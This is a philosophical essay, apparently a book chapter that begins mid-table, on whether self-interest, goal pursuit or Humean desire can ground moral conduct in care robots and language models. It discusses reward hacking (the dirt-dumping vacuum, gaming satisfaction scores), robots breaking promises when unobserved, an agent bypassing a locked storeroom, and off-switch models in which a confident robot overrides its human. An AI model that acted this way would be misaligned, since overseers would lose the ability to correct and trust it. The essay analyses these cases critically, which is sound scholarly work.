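| 1 in 2 | 3 |
| 1 in 4 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 11 |

Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers, who recognise each other 60% of the time. If straightforward maximisers fool them 20% of the time, both groups average 0.4. If they are fooled only 10% of the time, constrained maximisers average about 0.42 and straightforward maximisers about 0.37. If constrained maximisers recognise each other at most twice as often as they are fooled, they never do better than straightforward maximisers, however many of them there are.

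The condition treats r as given, although r depends on which disposition everyone else chooses. With a ratio of 5, for example, constraint serves an agent better than straightforward maximisation if more than a quarter of the population is constrained, and worse if less than a quarter is. A population of either sort can therefore sustain itself, and a selfish agent should join whichever it finds. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) similarly argues that Gauthier's reasoning fits only a single agent who enters a population of rule-followers, and fails when everyone is choosing a strategy rationally. This is a serious objection to deriving morality from rational choice, but it matters less for a new robot in a hospital, since the patients and nurses formed their dispositions before it arrived.

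Even if having a disposition is in someone's interest, it may not be rational to act on it. Derek Parfit imagines a robber who threatens to hurt a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but the crazy things he does under its influence are still irrational. Gauthier holds that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to do what it leads to, and Parfit's example makes this hard to accept as a general principle. A robot with a fixed disposition to keep its promises would keep them whichever philosopher is right. But if Parfit is right, keeping them is sometimes irrational by the standard of self-interest, even though the robot benefits from having the disposition.

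### Programs that read each other's code

Mintoff also notices a gap in the definition of a constrained maximiser. If each of us will cooperate only if we expect the other to, we may both wait for ever. One could instead define constrained maximisers as those who cooperate with other constrained maximisers, but that definition is circular.

Programmers can't leave such a gap open, because a program has to do something. Peter Danielson's *Artificial Morality* (1992) tested strategies of this kind by writing the players as computer programs that could read and run one another. If a naive program runs its opponent to predict its move, the opponent may run it in turn, and neither ever makes a move. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Danielson wrote an approximate constrained maximiser that cooperates with its own copies, but it isn't guaranteed to reach a decision against every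 possible program.

Danielson also wrote a *reciprocal cooperator*, which cooperates only with players whose cooperation depends on its own. With the payoffs above, each program in the left-hand column scores as follows against the others:

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Constrained maximiser | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| **Always defects** | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
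| **Constrained maximiser** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The reciprocal cooperator does at least as well as the constrained maximiser against every opponent in the table, and it does better against the one that always cooperates by exploiting it. This is awkward for Gauthier, because self-interest then favours an agent that deals fairly with anyone able to retaliate and takes advantage of anyone who cooperates unconditionally.

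In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz generalized the idea of code-reading players as *program equilibrium*. Each player submits a program that receives the other program's code as input, and two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. A simple example is "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". Two players who submit it get 2/3 each, and a player who switched to anything else would get at most 1/3. The program only compares texts, so it avoids an endless loop, but a single extra space in one copy would prevent cooperation. A more robust program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Given enough time to search, two such programs cooperate even if their code differs, which follows from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic.

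Machines that could inspect one another would come close to Gauthier's transparent agents. But an inspector has to know that the code it sees is the code that is running. A language model's dispositions are also spread over billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read as they could read one of Danielson's programs. Transparency makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

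Danielson's approach does fix one problem with applying self-interest to machines, which is that they may have no interests. A robot's manufacturer chooses its disposition, and manufacturers do have interests. If hospitals can tell which robots keep their promises and will buy only those, a selfish manufacturer will build them, and the robots themselves needn't want anything.

### What a bargaining machine would need

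A machine would need considerable abilities to bargain in its own interest. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, argues that artificial systems could engage in "something like social-contract reasoning" if they could compare future actions, assess benefits and harms to themselves and others, make commitments, and regulate their behaviour accordingly. People could then negotiate terms with them that both sides would keep. Loyalty, guilt and forgiveness help humans live together under rules, but Railton thinks a machine could do so without such feelings.

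Railton draws an analogy with corporations, governments and universities, which have no unified consciousness or emotions but still make contracts, carry out obligations and hold others to theirs. The analogy is good evidence that a contracting party needs no feelings of its own, but weaker evidence that feelings can be absent altogether, since a corporation acts through people who have them and courts enforce its contracts. Railton mentions the need for countervailing institutions and says they are still a work in progress.

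Railton also doubts that selfishness builds communities. People with strongly Machiavellian personalities are more likely than others to play the "economically rational" strategy in trust games, and some do very well by exploiting ordinary people. But that strategy is not the predominant disposition in any known human community. Railton suggests that a machine could respond reliably to what matters ethically by modelling people's inner states and giving their goals intrinsic weight in its decisions. A self-interested machine could do the modelling, but it would give people's goals weight only as far as this served its own. So Railton's argument removes an obstacle to moral machines without supporting the view that self-interest is enough for moral conduct.

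Calculating one's advantage is hard too. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, counts strategic dynamics among the things that make ethical problems intractable, which roughly means that the computing time they require grows extremely fast as they get bigger. A complete strategy for a two-round prisoner's dilemma specifies an opening move and a reply to each of the four possible outcomes of the first round, so there are 32 possible strategies. For three rounds there are 2,097,152, and for four about 4 × 10²⁵. A large number of strategies doesn't prove that a game is hard, because there may be a shortcut to the best one. But Stenseke finds intractability in most of the problems that ethical theories pose, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. A selfish machine would often have to settle for a simple rule, which could be "keep your promises" but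 could also be "always defect".

### The weak and the easily fooled

A constrained maximiser cooperates only if it gains by doing so. A patient with advanced dementia may have nothing to offer a care robot. The robot then gains nothing from mutual cooperation, so it has no reason to constrain itself. Gauthier accepts that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage. Most people would take this as a sign that morality has some other basis.

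One reply is that others can bargain on the patient's behalf. Her daughter might refuse to deal with a hospital whose robots neglect her mother. But the robot's obligation would then be to the daughter, and a patient without relatives would have no protection. Some also suggest that the strong should agree to protect the weak because they may one day be weak themselves. This is sensible for people, but a robot cannot develop dementia. John Rawls avoids the problem by having the parties choose principles without knowing who they will be. Gauthier's bargainers do know who they are, and if he took that knowledge away, he would be assuming the impartiality he was trying to derive.

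The difficulty could also arise with the roles reversed. Railton expects that people will have to negotiate with artificial agents whose cooperation is not entirely up to us. If such agents came to need nothing from humans, a morality of mutual advantage would give them no reason to spare us.

Skilled deception is another problem for Gauthier's argument. As straightforward maximisers get better at passing for constrained ones, q approaches p and their ratio approaches 1, below the 2 that constraint requires even in the best case. Gauthier rightly answers that constrained maximisers have every reason to get better at detecting impostors, but they may not stay ahead, and a sick person would struggle to detect deception by a machine that can produce any tone of voice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that such replies have not satisfied the critics, and that approaches like Gauthier's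 have been less influential than those based on social sanctions or on goods that only moral conduct can bring.

### Prudence and moral worth

Even Hobbes would not call a selfish agent just merely because it kept all its promises. He distinguishes just actions from just people, and holds that an unjust man who behaves well out of fear remains unjust, because "his will is not framed by the justice, but by the apparent benefit". A just man scorns to gain his comfort by fraud or by breaking a promise. Hobbes thinks such nobility is rare, so he prefers to rely on fear.

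Gauthier has a better answer than Hobbes's Foole to whether self-interest can lead to moral conduct. A constrained maximiser doesn't work out, promise by promise, whether keeping its word is in its interest. An agent can acquire a disposition for selfish reasons without acting on it for selfish reasons. For example, parents may teach a child to be honest because honest people get on in life, and the child may grow into an adult who tells the truth without thinking about getting on. Whether the agent then acts for the *right* reasons is a question for the account of rationality as responding to reasons. But an agent that would drop its scruples about a person as soon as she had nothing more to offer lacks something, because its promises to her depend on her usefulness in a way that a decent person's don't.

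### The promised call under bargaining

Hobbes might not count the robot's promise as binding, because he holds that a bare promise of a future gift creates no obligation, and the patient seems to have given nothing in return for the calls. Suppose instead that she agreed in return to stop ringing the nurses' desk every evening, which makes the robot's work easier, and that she has kept her side of the bargain. If finishing its chores is good for the robot, it is in the position of Hobbes's Foole.

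On the repeated-play argument, the robot should skip the call because *d*, the chance of detection, is zero. Hobbes would warn the robot not to count on other people's ignorance. That would be good advice for a real robot in a hospital, but in this hypothetical case their ignorance is certain.

A constrained maximiser would call the daughter. Whether the robot has a selfish reason to be one depends on what others could tell about it before the patient made the bargain. If the hospital tests its robots and rejects those that break promises when they think nobody is watching, the robot has a selfish reason to be the kind that calls, even though making this call means it gets fewer chores done. The manufacturer also has a selfish reason to build that kind of robot, because it wants to sell it. But if nobody tests the robots and the patient trusts anything with a kind voice, neither has a selfish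 reason to care about the call. Self-interest can therefore lead the robot to keep its promise if the patient is shrewd or the hospital is careful, but not if it makes the same promise to a trusting patient in a careless hospital.

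## Rationality as the effective pursuit of a goal

When AI engineers call an agent rational, they usually mean that it is good at choosing actions that lead to some goal. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave the best-known version of this idea in what became the field's standard textbook. An agent, for them, is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. What it is rational for an agent to do depends on four things:

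- *Percepts:* everything the agent has perceived so far.
- *Knowledge:* what it already knows about its environment.
- *Actions:* what it is able to do.
- *Performance measure:* the standard of success, which gives a score to the way things turn out in the environment.

A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected score, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. The score has to be *expected* because nobody can foresee everything. Russell and Norvig imagine a pedestrian who crosses an empty street and is killed by a door that falls off a passing airliner. Crossing wasn't irrational, because the pedestrian had no way to foresee the accident.

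### The vacuum cleaner

The textbook's running example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. A very simple program makes it suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square.

We need a performance measure to judge whether this program is rational. A computer science course at Drake University compares two. The first gives one point for every square the machine cleans. The second gives one point for every clean square at each time step and subtracts one point for each move.

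Suppose both squares start dirty, the machine starts in A and runs for ten steps, and clean squares stay clean. The simple program cleans both squares in three steps, then moves back and forth for the other seven. It scores 2 on the first measure, the highest possible score. It scores only 10 on the second, while a program that stopped moving once both squares were clean would score 17. So the simple program is rational by the first measure and irrational by the second.

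If the machine can also dump its dirt back on the floor, a third program could clean one square, dump the dirt there and clean it again.

| Program | One point per square cleaned | One point per clean square per step, minus one per move |
|---|---|---|
| Suck if dirty, otherwise change squares | 2 | 10 |
| Clean both squares, then stop | 2 | 17 |
| Clean one square, dump the dirt, repeat | 5 | 5 |

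By the first measure, the dumping program is now the rational one. Russell and Norvig warned in 1995 that if you measure success by the amount of dirt cleaned up, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt every morning. They write that you really want a clean floor, but that is harder to measure than the weight of the dirt. The person who chose the measure made the mistake, since the machine reasons perfectly well.

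### Limited time

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) surveyed the field in *(Ir)rationality in AI* and found that even within AI, researchers don't agree on a single definition of a rational agent. Following Russell, they distinguish four standards. A *perfectly rational* agent maximises expected utility with every action. A *calculatively rational* agent would eventually find the best action, but perhaps too late to use it. An agent with *bounded rationality*, the economist Herbert Simon's term, takes the first option it finds that is good enough. A *bounded-optimal* agent does as well as any agent could with the same computing resources.

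Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, explain why engineers need bounded optimality. A calculatively rational chess program eventually chooses the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time. This problem comes from asking which *action* is best while ignoring the time needed to work out the answer. Russell and Subramanian instead ask which *program* is best for a given machine. If V(l, M, E) is the expected score of program *l* on machine *M* in a set of environments *E*, the bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest V among all the programs that *M* can run. Such a program always exists for a machine with finite memory, though finding it may be very hard.

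They illustrate the idea with a mail-sorting machine, which must route each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three procedures for reading an address. One takes 2 seconds and produces a result worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and is worth 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and is worth 0.7. If the next letter always comes after exactly 8 seconds, the machine should use the slowest procedure. But if the next letter is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the slowest procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time and is worth 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on average. The 5-second procedure is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average, so it is better than the slowest one despite being less accurate.

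A bounded-optimal care robot might similarly follow a crude rule such as "phone at seven" because it has no time to weigh up each evening afresh. An observer could mistake this shortcut for a lack of thought or for moral principle. Bounded optimality changes how well an agent can be expected to pursue its goal, but it restricts the goal no more than perfect rationality does.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also suggest why language models often seem irrational. The models may be achieving the aims of their training quite well, while people judge their answers by some other measure. This is plausible, and it means that calling a model irrational can reflect a mismatch between the two measures rather than a flaw in the model's reasoning.

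### Whose goal it is

Unlike self-interest, which concerns the agent's own advantage, a performance measure can concern anything. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as "external to the agent", meaning that it defines the problem the designer has to solve and the machine need not contain any representation of it. The course notes *FAIKR Intelligent Agents*, which follow the textbook, add that machines have no desires or preferences of their own, so the measure is at first in the mind of the designer or the users.

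A hospital could score a care robot solely by how many hours its patients sleep without pain. A rational robot would then run its battery flat or wreck its own arm if that would give a patient another hour of painless sleep and no patient would need the robot later. The robot's goal does not include its own welfare, if it has any.

A selfless goal can lead to conduct that looks selfish. The same robot might guard its charger from the other robots because it can't help anyone with an empty battery. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Someone who saw only this behavior would probably conclude, wrongly, that the robot was selfish.

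It would also be wrong to conclude that a machine is ethical because it maximises its measure. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) comes close to this. It argues that if maximising utility is the standard for how an agent ought to act, then nobody can act rationally but unethically, so we should call utility-maximising agents "ethical" and keep "rational" for something broader. But this follows only if the utility function already includes everything that matters morally. The dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner maximises its measure, yet it would be odd to call it ethical. The paper is more convincing when it points out that we ordinarily mean much more by "rational" than scoring well, including a connection with reasons.

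### The intentional stance

If the measure is in the designer's mind, the machine itself may not have a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that we are entitled to say it has one when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Someone playing chess against a computer can't follow its calculations but, by assuming that it "wants" to win, can predict that it will capture an undefended queen. Dennett uses the term *intentional stance* for predicting a system's behavior by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. On this view, we can attribute a goal to the machine without finding the goal inside it or settling whether it is conscious.

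The stance may let us attribute goals to too many things. We can predict that a stone will stay where it is by assuming that it wants to, but we can make the same prediction just by knowing that stones don't move by themselves. So we should attribute a goal to something only if doing so improves on the predictions we could make without it.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, to the left or the right with equal probability. To measure how far the mouse is directed at the cheese, one first works out how a cheese-seeking mouse would behave at each level of success. At each level, one assumes the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so as not to build in anything else about the mouse. Then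 one takes the level that best predicts what the mouse really does, and compares this prediction with a random guess:

goal-directedness = (average log-probability of the mouse's moves under the best goal-based prediction) − (average log-probability under a random guess).

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives it an 80% chance of doing so. The first term is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. The second is ln 0.5, about −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69. Such regular avoidance is hardly an accident either, though MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give its score a minus sign.

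The measure has some sensible properties. No system gets a positive score for a goal it can't affect, so the stone doesn't get one. Success at an easy goal also counts for less. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target an agent had to reach in a small grid. The agent's score for the stated goal fell as the target grew, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on which goals one thinks of testing. Any system that behaves predictably gets full marks for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so it would be pointless to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. The score also depends on the situations in which one observes the system. The timer wired to a telephone would get full marks for the goal of reaching the daughter. It would differ from an agent only if she changed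 her number. The timer would keep calling the old number, while an agent that wanted to reach her would look for the new one. They suggest that changing a system's circumstances in this way might separate true goals from apparent ones, but leave this for later work.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. One of their reasons is that we can always describe goals more or less finely. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, some protein, or just to stop being hungry. Another is that real agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may walk away as a bluff. Predicting its behaviour then means modelling what it thinks the other will think, which quickly becomes too much to compute.

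The first problem arises for the care robot too. It has phoned the daughter every evening so far. Its goal may be to keep its promise, to connect the two women, or never to be caught breaking its word, and all three goals may have led to the same calls. On the first evening when nobody would find out about a missed call, the first two goals still require the robot to phone, but the third doesn't. A record of good behaviour can therefore fit several goals, so testers have to look for situations in which those goals would lead to different actions. This doesn't make every description of the robot's goal equally good, since some will wrongly predict what it does in such a situation.

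### How hard language models try

An agent can miss a goal because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. The mouse with an 80% record may have a poor nose. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by defining goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". An agent's score is

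An agent's rationality in pursuing a goal can be measured as (its actual result − the result of acting at random) / (the result of fully using its abilities − the result of acting at random).

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, chosen from a set of up to five, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading was off by about 10%. In a separate test, the researchers asked it only to find the height of one block, and they used its errors to simulate the tower it could have built by measuring just as carefully in the main task. Suppose that random choice gives towers of 15 cm on average, full use of the model's measuring skill would give 17 cm, and its real towers average 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has.

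Most of the models did not do their best. They all took fewer measurements when the measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

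The method is still current, although these models are long out of date. The results also depend on which goal one has in mind, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring may be pursuing brevity effectively rather than lacking a goal.

A perfect score for goal-directedness is not a moral ideal. Everitt and colleagues describe excessive goal-directedness as a precondition for an AI system to use unethical means. They write that many ethical principles rely on agents being only partly goal-directed. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. One could reply that "make money without fraud" is another goal, which an agent could pursue wholeheartedly. The two descriptions differ only when the agent finds a dishonest way to make money that nobody thought to exclude.

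In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Perhaps the model had learned from stories and games that a key is there for a reason.

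Arghal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity and used them to recover a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and the goal, and some of the moves the model was about to make. The model's actions mostly fitted this map. Such evidence is useful when behaviour is ambiguous, because it can help show whether a model that took a wrong turn had the goal in the wrong place on its map or turned the wrong way despite having it in the right place. It doesn't show why the model was heading for the goal, which in this case was because the researchers had told it to.

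Some researchers want to use such tests to decide how closely to supervise a system. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari, who took their definition of intentionality from American case law and philosophical writing on intent. On the protocol's scale for purpose, a system that only reacts is at level 0, one that can restate its goal but is easily diverted is at level 1, and one that keeps its goal within a single context is at level 2. A high level is a reason for caution, because a system that can't be diverted from its goal is dangerous if the goal is wrong.

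### Fixed objectives

Russell's textbook taught a generation of engineers to build agents that maximise a given measure, but he has since become the best-known critic of this approach. He calls it the "standard model" of AI and thinks it suffers from the King Midas problem. Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. People can rarely write down everything they care about, and a machine that pursues what they did write down may ruin the rest. This problem gets worse as the machine gets better at pursuing its goal.

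An agent that values only completing its task has no reason to treat a restriction as anything but an obstacle. Suppose the care robot has to fetch a patient's medicine and finds the storeroom locked. If it values only delivering the medicine, it will look for another way in, such as a window or a nurse's key card. A person would usually take the locked door as a sign that somebody didn't want them to go in, but an agent built to finish the task would need something besides that goal to make it consider this.

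Russell proposes that machines should pursue *our* objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. A machine would then have a reason to pay attention when someone tries to stop it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) works out this reason in a small model. A robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain whether an action it is considering would be good for her. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch it off.

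Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and that she knows which. The robot's options have these expected values:

- *Acting at once:* 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- *Switching itself off:* 0.
- *Deferring to her:* 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is best because she blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. The robot needs no special respect for off switches. It welcomes being switched off, because this happens only when its plan was bad by the standard it cares about. In general, its incentive to defer is

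Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where *U* is the action's value to the human and π(U) is the probability that she lets the robot go ahead. Here Δ is 6 − 2 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if she always judges correctly, Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be good and could be bad.

People make mistakes, though. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 − 10e. This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. By the same calculation, a robot that gives the action a probability *p* of being good, where *p* is at least one half, should defer only if *e* is less than 1 − p, meaning that she is less likely to misjudge the action than the robot is to be wrong in taking it. A robot that is 95% sure should defer only if her error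 rate is below 5%, and a robot that is certain should not defer if she ever makes mistakes.

Sometimes this is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible. But it also means that whether a robot lets itself be switched off depends on its own estimate of how often it is wrong and how often we are. A robot that is wrongly certain that it knows what a confused patient wants will override her, believing this is for her good. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with a human of limited rationality, a robot must be uncertain if it is to leave its off switch alone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this requirement as a fine balance, since a robot must also be confident enough to be useful.

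The robot in this game is still goal-directed in the textbook's sense. It has one final goal, to do what is best by the human's preferences, and it is uncertain only about what that goal requires. So the game shows that a machine effectively pursuing a goal can behave well towards an off switch, provided that the goal is to satisfy someone else's preferences.

### Reasoning about which ends are good

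The philosophers Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, think Russell's proposal is a step in the right direction but doesn't go far enough. His machine works out what people want and helps them get it, but people sometimes want things that aren't good. Wright and Sparks think a machine should also respond to normative reasons, the considerations that count in favour of an end, and that a machine that pursues pointless ends very cleverly isn't really intelligent.

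In a companion paper in *Human-Centered AI*, Sparks and Wright (2023) compare two models of the people whom such a machine is supposed to help. On the economic model, people are rational if their preferences are consistent. On a model inspired by Aristotle, rationality also includes having good ends. Their example is Ebenezer, who neglects his friends and everything else for money, and would make the same choice after any amount of reflection. A machine with the economic model should help him get richer. A machine with the Aristotelian model would conclude that he has the wrong end, because money is worth having only in the right amount, as part of a good life.

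The second example is Sherlock, an addict who judges that he should quit but keeps using the drug. A machine with the economic model has to decide whether his words or his actions show what he really prefers. Economists could add a second-order preference, in this case a preference not to want the drug, but consistency alone gives the machine no reason to favour that preference over his desire for the drug. The machine could make Sherlock just as consistent by persuading him to stop minding his addiction as by helping him quit. An Aristotelian machine would side with his judgement that he should quit.

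Sherlock's case is more persuasive because the machine can appeal to his own view of what is good for him. With Ebenezer it has only its own view, and Sparks and Wright take the resulting objections seriously. One is that if a machine may overrule us when it thinks our ends are bad, we lose the control the off switch was meant to give us. They reply that the machine would have to learn about human virtue from humans, since only people with human feelings can know firsthand what courage or compassion requires. This gives the machine a reason to listen to us, but it doesn't explain why the machine should obey us once it thinks it has learned enough.

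Another objection is that Ebenezer may have a right to run his life badly as long as he harms nobody else. Reasonable people also disagree about what a good life is, and a machine that acted on one answer would impose it on everyone. Sparks and Wright admit that they can't fully answer this, and consider a more limited standard, under which the machine would defer to people about their own good and refuse only to help them harm others. A practical objection is that a machine can observe what people choose, but would need far more information to learn what is objectively good for them, and nobody has the formal tools for this yet.

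The thinner standard seems better for a machine that assists people. It still supports the central point against Russell, since a machine that refuses to help with harmful projects is judging ends as well as means. The claim about intelligence is less convincing. We call some swindlers brilliant without approving of swindling, and the "orthogonality thesis", that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, fits Hume's view that reason serves desire. Wright and Sparks do establish that the rationality required for moral agency includes more than skill in pursuing a goal, because a machine could have all of that skill and never ask whether the goal was worth pursuing.

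### The promised call as a means to a goal

Whether the robot should phone the daughter depends on its performance measure. A robot that the hospital scores by finished chores should skip the call, while one scored by how often mother and daughter are in touch should make it. The two robots are equally rational, and neither is selfish.

Suppose the hospital wants its patients to be happy and scores the robot by how satisfied they say they are. The patient won't find out about the missed call but may well notice unfinished chores, so a rational robot would skip the call to finish them. The hospital has measured a sign of what it wanted, which is the same mistake as weighing the dirt. A robot of the kind Russell recommends, whose goal is to satisfy the patient's actual preferences, would count a missed call as a loss even if she never learned of it. It should phone unless she would rather have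 the chores done, and if it isn't sure, it should ask her.

For all these robots, the promise matters only as far as keeping it improves the score. A designer could include promises in the measure, but would have to be careful. If a robot got a point for every promise it kept, it could raise its score by promising to do things it was going to do anyway. A robot that instead lost a point for every promise it broke would phone the daughter tonight, if the point was worth more than the chores, but it would avoid making any more promises.

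## Hume's view that reason serves desire

Engineers give a machine a goal, and the machine works out how to reach it. David Hume thought that people's reason similarly works out how to reach goals set by their desires. He argued for this in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), chiefly in the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*. If he was right, a machine could reason perfectly and still have no motive to do anything, moral or otherwise.

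### The argument

Hume's argument has three premises, though he doesn't number them himself:

1. Every action needs a motive.
2. Reason yields only beliefs, whether about relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or about matters of fact.
3. Beliefs alone do not motivate anyone.

It follows that reason alone moves nobody to act.

Hume supports the third premise with everyday examples. A merchant adds up what he owes someone because he wants to pay the debt, and without some such purpose he would have no use for the sum. It can't matter to us that one thing causes another if we don't care about either. Reason can redirect a desire we already have, by showing us what would satisfy it, or remove one. Someone who longs for a fruit because it looks delicious will stop wanting it on learning that it tastes foul, but reason has only corrected the belief on which the longing depended.

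Hume also concludes that reason can't resist a desire, since only an impulse can hold back another impulse and reason supplies none. When we seem to be torn between reason and passion (his word for desires and emotions alike), we are torn between two passions, one of them so calm that we mistake it for reason. This is why he writes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". A passion can be unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work, and even then Hume puts the fault in the belief. A man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched would be monstrous, but by this standard he need not have made any mistake in his reasoning.

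The modern version is the *Humean theory of motivation*, which holds that every action comes from a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. The care robot's belief that the daughter is waiting wouldn't by itself make it phone. It would also have to want something that phoning could achieve.

### Direction of fit

Hume also argues that passions don't represent anything. A belief can be true or false because it is a sort of copy of how things are, but anger and thirst don't copy anything, so no truth can contradict them. This claim seems too strong, since a desire to phone one's daughter is surely *about* her.

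Later philosophers kept Hume's point without the exaggeration by distinguishing two *directions of fit*. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he should correct the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, he should change what is in the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list, because they are supposed to fit the world, and desires are like the shopper's, because they make us try to change the world to fit them. A care robot might have "floor mopped" both in its log of finished chores and in its list of chores to do. If the floor is dirty, the log is wrong, but the to-do list is not, and the robot should mop the floor.

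### The moral version

Later in the *Treatise*, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume applies this view to ethics. People often refrain from acts because they think them unjust, so morality influences what they do. Reason alone has no such influence. Hume concludes that we don't learn the difference between right and wrong by reason alone.

One can doubt the first step, because some people know that something is wrong and don't care. Perhaps moral beliefs move only those who already want to behave decently. If so, reason might discover what is right without moving anyone, and Hume's conclusion about the source of morality wouldn't follow, though his point about motivation would survive. Hume writes that it is "one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it". He is arguing against philosophers who thought that the same moral laws bind every rational being.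 He thinks they would have to prove that knowing these laws moves every well-disposed mind, however different those minds are otherwise, and he doubts that anyone could prove this without experience of those minds. Even if a language model answered every moral question correctly, we couldn't take this connection between moral knowledge and motivation for granted in its case.

### Desires for other people's good

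On Hume's theory, actions serve the agent's desires, but those desires can be for other people's benefit. Hume says it would not be contrary to reason to accept total ruin to spare a stranger some slight discomfort. Readers sometimes mistake him for an egoist because they assume that acting on one's own desires means acting for one's own benefit.

In *Of Self-love*, an appendix to his later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume argues against egoism. He describes a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child, then dies of grief when the child's death frees her from the work. It is hard to see what she stood to gain. He also explains why people's enjoyment of helping their friends does not prove egoism. We enjoy eating because we were already hungry, and a person without vanity takes no pleasure in praise. Similarly, a friend's happiness pleases us because we already wanted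 it. This is a good reply to Sen's view that acting from sympathy is egoistic, because the pleasure Sen relies on may depend on a desire for something other than pleasure.

According to *Hume's Two Enquiries* (2020), Hume rejected egoism completely only after the *Treatise*, perhaps under the influence of Joseph Butler. But even in the *Treatise* he held that people are capable of limited generosity, and his ethics rests on what he calls sympathy, our tendency to pick up the feelings of others. We approve of kindness because we share in the pleasure of those who benefit from it, including people we will never meet. A Humean moral machine would therefore need concern for others, and perhaps also affective empathy, the capacity to feel what they feel.

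### Can a belief move us on its own?

The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in 1970 that people often act on a belief about what they should do without any independent desire to do it. Suppose a tired woman visits a former neighbour in hospital because she thinks she ought to. If asked, she would say that she wanted to go home. We can still say that she "wanted" to visit, since she did so on purpose, but this may only be another way of saying that her belief moved her.

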